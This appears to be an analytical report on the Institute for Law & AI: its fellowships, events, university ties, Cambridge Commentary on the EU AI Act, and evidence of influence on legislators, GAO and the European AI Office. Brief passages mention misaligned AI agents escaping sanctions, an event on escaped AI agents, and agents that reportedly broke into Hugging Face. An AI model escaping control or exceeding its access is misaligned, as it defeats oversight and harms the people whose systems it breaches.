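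In the Legal Frontiers track, for example, the economist Henry Thompson built a simple model of AI agents whose goals conflict with those of humans. He found that ordinary constraints, such as budgets and government sanctions, could still lead the agents to behave normally. On this view, good institutions can partly make up for poor technical alignment. The result depends on the agents being unable to escape the sanctions, which people who worry about powerful AI doubt.

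LawAI also appoints Research Scholars to one-year visiting positions, which pay $100,000 to $121,000, or more for senior scholars, according to a LawAI job description. A newer programme, the Law & AI Academic Fellowship, pays $130,000 to people who want to become law professors in the United States. Universities usually provide such posts, as visiting assistant professorships in which young scholars write papers before applying for permanent jobs. The fellowship gives LawAI, which is privately funded, some influence over what future professors write about. But law schools will still decide whom to hire, so outsiders will be able to judge the programme by whether its fellows become professors.

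### Checking the application figures

| Programme | Applications | Places | Admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer fellowship, 2020 | 72 | 6 | 8% |
| Summer fellowship, 2021 | 148 | 15 | 10% |
| Summer Institute, 2022 | 473 | 35 | 7% |
| Fellowships, 2024 | 638 | – | – |
| Fellowships, 2025 | 6,089 | – | – |

In its annual report for 2025, LawAI says fellowship applications grew 9.5-fold that year, which matches the totals of 638 for 2024 and 6,089 for 2025. It also reports 4,971 applications to the summer fellowship, "a 6.8x increase over the previous year". If that meant 6.8 times as many, there would have been about 731 summer applications in 2024, more than the 638 for all fellowships that year.

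The numbers fit if LawAI was describing the size of the increase. Summer fellowship applications rose from 638 to 4,971, an increase of 4,333, or 6.8 times the original figure. The other 1,118 applications in 2025 were presumably for the first winter fellowship, which had no counterpart in 2024. The fairest measure of growth is therefore for the summer fellowship alone, which received 7.8 times as many applications as the year before, a very large increase.

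There may be fewer applicants than applications, however, because someone who applies to all three tracks has to submit three applications. The form for the 2027 EU fellowship takes only 20 to 30 minutes, and LawAI will pay $1,000 to an eligible person who refers a successful candidate. If LawAI had similar rules in 2025, they would have raised the number of applications. General interest in AI careers was also growing, so the increase is weak evidence of how many suitable candidates the fellowship attracted.

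LawAI calls the summer fellowship highly selective, but its annual report does not give the number of places. If it took 50 fellows in summer 2025, for example, it accepted about 1% of applications. Even with 100 fellows, the rate would have been far below those of 2020 and 2021.

### Scores and alumni

Participants have rated the programmes highly. The 2020 fellows rated their enjoyment 6.8 out of 7 on average, and the 2021 fellows gave 4.5 out of 5 when asked whether they were glad to have taken part. Participants in the Oxford institute rated their likelihood of recommending it 9.1 out of 10, and the 2025 EU fellows gave 9.6. The questions and scales changed, so these scores do not show whether the programmes improved. LawAI's 2025 report gives no score for the other two tracks.

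A high score is evidence that a programme was well organised and that people liked it, but it does not show that anyone's career changed. The Legal Priorities Project came closer to measuring effects on careers when it asked the Oxford participants, four months after the institute, what had come of it. One had turned down a job at a corporate law firm to look for policy work, and another had started a working group on law and AI. But the project published only some of the answers and admitted that it had lacked the staff to follow up more closely with participants and other applicants.

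It is also hard to tell how much the fellowship helped the alumni whom LawAI features. One of the three in its 2025 report is Alexandra Jumper, a Harvard-trained lawyer who had clerked for two federal judges and worked at the State Department. She now works at LawAI. The fellowship may have given her an opening she would not have found otherwise, but someone with her record could probably have moved into AI policy another way.

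LawAI could estimate the fellowship's effect on careers by comparing fellows with the applicants it came closest to accepting. It has thousands of applicants, so it should have no trouble finding enough of these runners-up. Suppose that 18 of 30 fellows work in AI policy two years later, and so do 15 of 30 runners-up. The fellowship would then account for about three careers, whereas counting successful alumni would credit it with 18. A difference of three could easily arise by chance, so LawAI would have to combine several years of results.

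There is better evidence that the programmes help LawAI recruit. Matthijs Maas and Villalobos joined the project as full-time researchers after their 2021 fellowships. Madalina Nicolai, another of the three featured alumni, is now a Research Scholar at LawAI, and the third, Thompson, is an assistant professor at the University of Mississippi. Among the early fellows, Cecil Abungu (2020) set up a fellowship in Nairobi, and Amal Sethi (2021) helped organise the Hamburg conference on longtermism and the law. LawAI says other alumni have gone to public bodies, AI companies and think tanks, but gives no totals. Most of the people it mentions joining the European AI Office had been Research Scholars, not summer fellows.

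### Conferences and workshops

Sethi's 2022 conference drew 67 applications for 29 places. Eight months later, one participant reported that feedback from the conference had helped improve a paper that a journal then accepted. The Legal Priorities Project thought the conference might have been too broad and considered holding events on narrower questions in future.

LawAI's three events in 2025 had a narrower focus, since all were about AI. More than 200 people took part, along with over 50 experts and moderators.

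- The Summer Institute on Law and AI lasted five days in Airlie, Virginia. Students, professionals and academics discussed liability, insurance and export controls, and heard speakers including Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher.
- The Workshop on Law-Following AI brought legal scholars and AI researchers to Christ's College, Cambridge, for two days.
- The Cambridge Forum on Law and AI spent four days on EU law. Participants could present unfinished papers in short talks and get comments on them.

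The workshop left the most useful public record. Its organisers published proceedings that include serious objections to LawAI's proposal, such as the comparison with perfect enforcement. LawAI also printed feedback from a participant who said they strongly disagreed with some speakers. Both would be less likely at an event that only recruited supporters.

LawAI planned to hold all three events again in 2026 and to add a summer school on law-following AI for early-career academics. Its August event with CSIS on escaped AI agents was aimed more at current policy than at training. According to LawAI, a member of Congress gave the keynote, and a policy manager from Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into, gave a technical presentation.

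### Universities and individual professors

The founders never opened the law school centre they had considered in 2020. LawAI's ties to universities vary a good deal in strength.

| Institution | Tie | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| University of Hamburg | Conference on longtermism and the law, 2022 | One joint event |
| Global Priorities Institute, Oxford | Workshop on setting priorities in legal research, 2022 | One joint event |
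| ITAM, Mexico City | Winter taught there; the project paid students about $1,500 to run reading groups | Individual post and small stipends |
| University of Cambridge | *Cambridge Commentary* | Continuing joint project |
| University of Cambridge | Winter's assistant professorship | Individual post |
| Ten American law schools | Research affiliates and visiting or non-resident fellows | Individual posts |

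Winter's Cambridge post is at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, an AI research centre, according to *Dr Christoph Winter*, a profile from the university's Centre for Science and Policy. The university appointed him as an individual, based on his scholarship, and the appointment does not make LawAI part of Cambridge.

LawAI's 2025 list of affiliates includes academics at the law schools of Alabama, Arkansas, Denver, Drexel, Fordham, Pennsylvania and Texas. Its visiting and non-resident fellows add Houston, Minnesota and Touro. None of them is at Harvard, where the Legal Priorities Project began. Their universities have not endorsed LawAI's work, and the affiliates do not always agree with one another. Frazier and Weil, for example, disagreed over the federal moratorium. But the network gives LawAI access to people who teach future lawyers and publish in law reviews. Alan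 Rozenshtein and Chinmayi Sharma, for instance, co-wrote an article on open AI models that the Wisconsin Law Review accepted for 2026.

Becoming a university centre might have given LawAI students, a library and more permanent funding. It would also have placed the institute under the university's rules on hiring and outside work, and a dean might have worried about staff drafting bills for legislators. These drawbacks may be why LawAI stayed independent, but it has not publicly explained the decision.

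### The Cambridge Commentary

LawAI launched the *Cambridge Commentary* in April 2026, after its EU team spent much of late 2025 on the research. The commentary began with Chapter V of the EU AI Act, on general-purpose AI models, and LawAI adds further parts as they are ready. About a dozen outside contributors write for it, and LawAI staff edit their work.

An early version of LawAI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) names the Leverhulme Centre as the partner at Cambridge, while a later version names the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. Both are part of the university, so LawAI has a real institutional tie to Cambridge. But Winter is the commentary's general editor, LawAI's director and a member of the Cambridge faculty, so the partnership is weaker evidence of outside approval than one between unconnected organizations would be.

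The *Cambridge Commentary* sets out competing readings of the law, while traditional legal commentaries often tell readers which interpretation is correct or most widely accepted. Its approach suits a law that courts have hardly interpreted. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act turns "systemic risk" into a flexible and uncertain legal category rather than settling what it means. If he is right, a commentary that presented one definition as settled would mislead readers.

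The method has drawbacks. A company that wants to do as little as possible can pick the least demanding reading and cite a scholarly work in support. The editors also have to decide which readings are reasonable enough to include, and one of them, Winter, has a stake in the subject because he advised the European AI Office on the code of practice that helps companies comply with the same chapter. That experience makes him better informed, but readers should know about it when the commentary deals with the code.

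Article 53(1)(c), in Chapter V, can be read in very different ways. It requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting reservations of rights, "including through state-of-the-art technologies", in the words of the European Commission's *Article 53*. These reservations come from a 2019 directive that lets people copy works for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved the right in a machine-readable way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists as unsettled what counts as machine-readable apart from robots.txt (a file that tells automated programs which parts of a website to avoid) and whether the duty covers training outside the EU.

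Suppose an American company trains a model in Texas on pictures from a French photographer's website and sells the model in Europe. Her robots.txt file lets the company's software in, but her terms of use forbid AI training in ordinary French. On a narrow reading, she has not reserved her rights, because simple software must be able to recognise a machine-readable notice, or the company would have to interpret the terms of millions of websites. On a broad reading, her terms are machine-readable because language models can read French, and the phrase about state-of-the-art technologies suggests that developers should use such tools. The broad reading becomes more convincing as the models improve and checking gets cheaper.

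The company might also argue that EU copyright law does not govern copying in Texas, so a policy of complying with that law need not cover the training. Recital 106 of the Act supports the opposite view, since it applies the duty to training outside the EU. But recitals help courts interpret an EU law and are not binding by themselves, so the company could still rely on the wording of the article. The EU's better reply is that the duty is a condition of selling the model in Europe, which it can impose without regulating copying abroad. If a court agreed, regulators could penalise the company for an inadequate policy even if the photographer could not sue in Europe over the copying in Texas.

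In November 2025, a Munich court ruled in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that song lyrics a model had memorised and reproduced were infringing copies. The ruling concerns what a model produces and does not settle either question about the developer's copyright policy.

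## How far the work reached government staff

LawAI's lawyers have briefed congressional staff, sat on a federal expert panel and advised the European AI Office. A list like that can look like influence, but a meeting proves only that somebody agreed to meet. The evidence falls into four levels:

- Access: officials met LawAI's people or heard them speak.
- Use: officials asked for advice on a particular piece of work, or cited it.
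- Adoption: an official text or policy matches the advice.
- Effect: something happened that would not have happened without the advice.

If a LawAI lawyer briefs a Senate aide on how a bill defines "frontier model", that is access. If the aide then sends her the next draft to review, that is use, and if her wording ends up in the bill, that is adoption. It is an effect only if the aide would not have got similar wording from someone else, which outsiders can rarely find out.

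No documented case clearly shows government staff doing more than using the work. The best outside record of any of these cases is *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress.

| Case | Level | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Mackenzie Arnold's statement to a Senate forum, November 2023 | Access | LawAI, and a published attendance list |
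| Arnold's place on a GAO panel, January 2025 | Use | GAO |
| Comments on California's draft report, April 2025 | Access | The LawAI staff who wrote them |
| Briefings for congressional staff on the moratorium, 2025 | Access | LawAI |
| Drafting and reviewing bills for legislatures, 2025 | Use | LawAI, without naming a bill |
| Christoph Winter's legal advice on the EU code of practice | Use | LawAI |
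| Winter's testimony to the European Parliament, July 2025 | Access | LawAI, with a link to Parliament's recording |
| Former scholars hired by the European AI Office | Access | LawAI |
| Event with Representative Suhas Subramanyam, August 2026 | Access | LawAI, with a public recording |

### Congress

LawAI's largest claim about Congress concerns the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. It reports that it briefed congressional staff, that its memos were "widely circulated", and that in June it became the "go-to advisor" on subjects from broadband funding to the lawsuits states might face. The memo on the Byrd Rule is dated a few days before it was published, which fits this account, since LawAI may well have shown it to people privately first.

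LawAI does not say how many offices it briefed, which parties they belonged to, or whether the staff had asked for the briefings. These details affect how strong the briefings are as evidence. An office that already opposed the moratorium would have wanted more arguments against it, while a briefing for an undecided senator's staff could have changed a vote. Aides expect such conversations to stay private, which is a fair reason not to name offices, but LawAI could publish the number of briefings by party and chamber without embarrassing anyone.

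LawAI says its services to state and federal legislatures in 2025 included drafting model legislation and regulation, reviewing proposed policy and answering separate legal questions. A legislator's office relies on an adviser's judgement much more when it asks for a draft than when it attends a briefing. The drafting claim would be stronger evidence if outsiders could check it, but without a bill number or confirmation from a legislator, they cannot tell whether LawAI's text became law or went unread.

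Arnold's two public appearances are easier to verify. He spoke at the Senate's AI Insight Forum in November 2023, but no bill is known to have come from his recommendations on liability. On 24 August 2026 he was on a panel at the event that LawAI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies held about escaped AI agents. Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat on the House subcommittee for cybersecurity, information technology and government innovation, gave the keynote. He was not there to take advice, and LawAI's account does not mention his views.

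Besides mandatory incident reporting, Arnold asked for a power to investigate, more insight into the models that companies use internally, and a government able to respond before the next major incident. If Subramanyam later sponsors a bill on these subjects, it would be worth comparing with those requests. The FRONTIER Act includes rules on incident reporting, but it cannot be a response to the event because its sponsors introduced it a month earlier.

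Citations would be better evidence than appearances. The Congressional Research Service writes reports on law and policy for members of Congress, and no report is known to cite LawAI. This is only weak evidence against influence, since the service's legal reports rely mostly on statutes and court decisions, and it also writes confidential memos for individual members. In committee records, the closest known thing to a citation is the document on the Senate Commerce Committee's website that contains the same conclusion as LawAI's about broadband money, but committee staff may have reached that conclusion by reading the bill themselves.

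Agency dockets, the public files that agencies keep on proposed rules, could show more clearly how far the work reached government staff. An agency has to respond to significant comments when it makes a rule, and its response may explain why it changed the text. Anyone may file a comment, so LawAI's known comment from June 2023, on federal cost-benefit analysis, shows only that it took part.

### The panel on privacy

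The GAO panel that included Arnold is the only case where a government body has itself published who advised it, how it chose them and what it did with their advice. The panel met online from 13 to 15 January 2025 to discuss how to protect privacy when using AI. The auditors drew candidates from a list made for an earlier report on generative AI, from previous panels and from colleagues' suggestions, and chose 12 people, three each from federal agencies, academia, nonprofits and industry. The other panellists included Cynthia Dwork, a Harvard computer scientist who helped invent a widely used method of protecting personal data, and Deirdre Mulligan, a senior White House technology official.

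The panel identified 10 privacy risks and 13 challenges in dealing with them. The auditors dropped three challenges that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets AI policy for federal agencies, could not reasonably be expected to address in guidance. For example, it cannot change a statute. They found that OMB's guidance fully addressed two of the other ten and partly addressed eight. In March 2026 GAO recommended that OMB give agencies examples of known privacy risks, and that it issue more guidance or help agencies share information on the remaining challenges.

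This counts as use, because the auditors asked for expert advice and based their assessment on it. They attribute the risks and challenges to the panel as a whole, so Arnold's contribution is unknown. They also state that the experts gave their own views, not necessarily those of their employers. Privacy in federal agencies is not closely related to LawAI's main work on frontier models, so the invitation is better evidence of Arnold's general reputation than of interest in LawAI's proposals.

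OMB fully addressed two challenges, a shortage of skills in the federal workforce and the difficulty of using privacy protections on a large scale, but probably for its own reasons. It issued the relevant memos in April 2025, under a president who took office five days after the panel ended, and GAO did not publish the panel's conclusions until 11 months after the memos. Not every match between the panel's conclusions and OMB's actions should therefore be treated as influence.

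It is also unclear whether the recommendations changed anything. The auditors sent OMB a draft and got no comments, and OMB had not answered their earlier questions about the gaps either. LawAI's *Mackenzie Arnold Participates in GAO Panel on AI Privacy Risks* (2026) fairly describes the panel and the recommendations but leaves out that OMB did not respond. GAO's report, which names Arnold in an appendix, was addressed to six members of Congress, including Maria Cantwell and Lori Trahan, who were both involved in the dispute over state AI laws.

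### Tracing comments in California

Citations cannot show whether LawAI's comments changed California's report on frontier AI, because Bommasani and colleagues summarised the feedback on the draft without names, as promised on the feedback form. The working group received more than 60 submissions, with at least a quarter each from academia, business and civil society.

Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, suggested new sentences on whistleblowers for the group's report. The final version includes none of them. It still refers to conduct that violates company policies, the phrase they most wanted the group to remove or qualify. It also leaves out their proposal for a government hotline and the state law they had pointed out, which already protects employees who report violations of the law.

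Two other changes fit the comments from LawAI's staff better. The group put more emphasis on updating thresholds, as the staff had asked, but it reported that many commenters wanted this. It also explained that the safe harbours in its transparency section were for outside researchers who test models, not for AI companies. Gabriel Weil and Arnold had argued against safe harbours for companies, so this is the change that most plausibly reflects LawAI's advice. The group still suggested that companies which follow best practices might reduce their liability, so the match is only partial.

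A match between LawAI's comments and the final report is weaker evidence of influence if the group was likely to write the same thing anyway. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that the group acted on LawAI's comments at 20%. If the group had a 50% chance of making the same change without them, seeing the change should raise that estimate only to 33%. Seeing a distinctive sentence that had a 5% chance of appearing without them would raise it to 83%. The group adopted the common request but not the distinctive sentences, so there is little reason to credit LawAI with much of the final report.

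LawAI's ideas could also have reached the group through people who reviewed the draft. LawAI lists one reviewer, Peter Salib, as a visiting senior fellow, and two others, Helen Toner and Yoshua Bengio, spoke at LawAI programmes in 2025. But all three have worked on AI policy independently of LawAI, and the group gave Salib's affiliation as the University of Houston.

The next step, from the report to a statute, is much better documented. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, that the bill sought to implement the report's recommendations. If a committee had written the same about a LawAI memo, that would be good evidence of adoption.

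### The European AI Office and Parliament

Winter's work on the EU's code of practice may be the most important case. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and the code helps companies comply with them. According to LawAI, Winter had a "unique legal advisory role" for the office on the drafting of the code's Safety and Security chapter, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, so good legal advice during drafting could have affected how they manage risk.

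LawAI gives no dates, pay or list of tasks for the role, and it does not identify any passage that Winter improved. A draft of the code mentioned "lawlessness" as a tendency that developers should consider in their models, which is close to LawAI's work on law-following AI. Winter might have suggested it, but so might any of the independent experts who drafted the code or the many companies, academics and campaigners who commented on it.

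In its annual report, LawAI calls the code the first comprehensive "legal framework" for general-purpose AI compliance in one place and voluntary guidance in another. The second description is accurate, because the AI Act imposes the legal duties and companies may show in other ways that they meet them. Emily Gillett, the interim head of the EU team, also wrote that the team had "contributed significantly" to putting the Act into practice, but she gives no example of this effect. EU residents have a legal right to request documents from the Commission, so a researcher could ask for Winter's terms of appointment and perhaps some of his advice.

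On 17 July 2025, Winter spoke to the European Parliament's special committee on the European Democracy Shield, which deals with threats to democracy. Members of the committees on the internal market and on civil liberties also took part. He recommended that the EU require AI agents to follow the law, arguing that voters could then change how agents behave by changing the law. He also asked for a stronger AI Office. Parliament's special committees can recommend legislation but cannot pass it, and no EU law is known to have adopted his proposal for agents.

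His second recommendation deserves some caution because of his ties to the office. He had advised it on the code, and two of LawAI's former scholars joined its staff that year. These ties helped him see what the office lacked, but also gave him reasons to want it to grow.

### Former scholars and fellows

Two former research scholars started at the AI Office in 2025, two more accepted offers to join in 2026, and a former summer fellow was due to start that year. LawAI does not name them or describe their jobs. Five is a large number for an institute with 28 staff, and the office evidently wanted lawyers with this training. LawAI also says that alumni have joined the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, but not how many.

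The best-known American example is Alasdair Phillips-Robins, the former fellow who worked at the Commerce Department and later publicly criticised its letter to Anthropic. Former fellows bring their own views to government, and LawAI has no authority over what they do there.

Hiring counts as access because it shows where people work, not what they changed. It may still matter more than a briefing, since an official in the AI Office might spend years writing guidelines and examining companies, while an aide can forget a memo within a week. The office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models were due to begin in the second half of 2026. If the office cited the *Cambridge Commentary* in a decision, that would be public evidence that it had used LawAI's work.

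Participants in LawAI's programs can also make government contacts before taking a government job. Max Katz, a policy adviser in the US Senate, spoke to the 2025 summer fellows, and a former National Security Council official who had worked on export controls spoke at that year's Summer Institute. These talks teach young lawyers how government works. They may also give LawAI contacts to call when a new bill appears, although LawAI has not reported any case of this.

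### What a charity may do for legislators

A 501(c)(3) charity may try to influence legislation as long as this is not a "substantial part" of its activities. Because that test is vague, many charities choose a test based on spending instead. Under the spending test, direct lobbying means sharing the charity's view of a specific bill or legislative proposal with legislators, their staff or other officials involved in making the law. Urging the public to contact legislators about such a bill or proposal is grassroots lobbying.

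Much of LawAI's known work would not count as lobbying, because advice on an audit, an agency's rules or the EU's voluntary code is not an attempt to influence legislation. Nonpartisan analysis is also exempt, even if it reaches a firm conclusion about a bill, as long as it sets out the facts fully and fairly and the charity does not send it only to people on one side. The memos on the moratorium could qualify for this exemption as published commentary, but a private briefing that urged staff to remove the moratorium probably would not.

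A charity's technical advice to a legislative committee does not count as lobbying if the committee requested it in writing and the answer is available to all its members. A request from a single legislator does not qualify. If LawAI drafted a bill for one senator and recommended that she introduce it, LawAI would probably have to count the cost as lobbying, which would be legal within the limits. Written requests from committees would also be good outside evidence that LawAI's work is used, and LawAI could publish them if the committees agreed.

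The spending limits leave a good deal of room. A charity may spend on lobbying up to 20% of its first $500,000 of spending on its charitable purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million a year. If all of LawAI's spending in 2025 counted towards the calculation, its limit was:

$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + 5% × $3.6 million = $405,000

That limit is about 8% of LawAI's budget, enough to employ between two and three people at its average staff cost. LawAI could spend no more than a quarter of it, about $101,000, on grassroots lobbying. On the same assumption, the total limit for 2024 was about $253,000.

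ProPublica's summaries of LawAI's tax returns for 2020 to 2024 have no line for lobbying, so they don't show whether LawAI reported any. On the full Form 990, a charity must state whether it lobbied or had chosen the spending test and, if so, give details in Schedule C. The 2025 return will be the most useful because it covers the moratorium and the legislation LawAI says it drafted that year.

### Private experts in understaffed offices

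This kind of help is open to a broader objection even if it stays within the lobbying limits. An office without its own experts is badly placed to judge outside experts who offer free help. Philanthropists decide which groups can afford to offer it, and so partly determine which dangers an aide hears about in detail. A small group concerned with AI in hiring or housing may have nobody free to redraft a clause overnight. The aide may also not know who funds the adviser, especially when most of the adviser's income comes from donors the public cannot identify.

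LawAI replies that public bodies badly need the help. Winter points out that Meta reportedly offered one AI researcher €190 million, more than the yearly budget of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the European AI Office or the UK's AI Security Institute. The comparison exaggerates how hard it is for public bodies to hire. Pay packages of that size usually cover several years, and a regulator does not have to hire that researcher. It needs lawyers and testers, many of whom earn far less, as LawAI's own salaries show.

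Other evidence of a shortage comes from people with no obvious interest in LawAI's growth. Several submissions in California questioned whether the state had enough technical expertise to regulate AI. The experts on the GAO panel said that federal agencies struggled to hire and train staff who understood both AI and privacy, though Arnold was one of the twelve experts. By LawAI's figures, CAISI's budget is only about twice what LawAI spent in 2025. That is too little for a federal testing body, and the government can also come to depend on a private legal institute of LawAI's size.

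If nonprofits stopped helping, legislative staff would still need someone to explain a clause on compute thresholds, and AI companies would gladly do it. Their lawyers know the technology well but have a more direct financial interest in the answer than nonprofits do. That gives staff a good reason to talk to LawAI, but it doesn't justify either side keeping the arrangement private, since the public can judge advice better when it knows who gave it and who paid for it.

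GAO's procedure is a reasonable model. It picked people from different kinds of institutions, asked them about investments, income, positions and relationships that might affect what they said, and published their names. But a truthful answer from Arnold about his income would have identified only LawAI, not its donors. A congressional office could use a one-page form to ask outside advisers for the same information and for their employers' largest funders.

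In the long run, it would be better for governments to employ more of these lawyers themselves. The former scholars at the AI Office are now public employees with a duty to act in the EU's interest. They may still think as LawAI taught them to, but their managers can overrule them, and companies can challenge the office's decisions in court.
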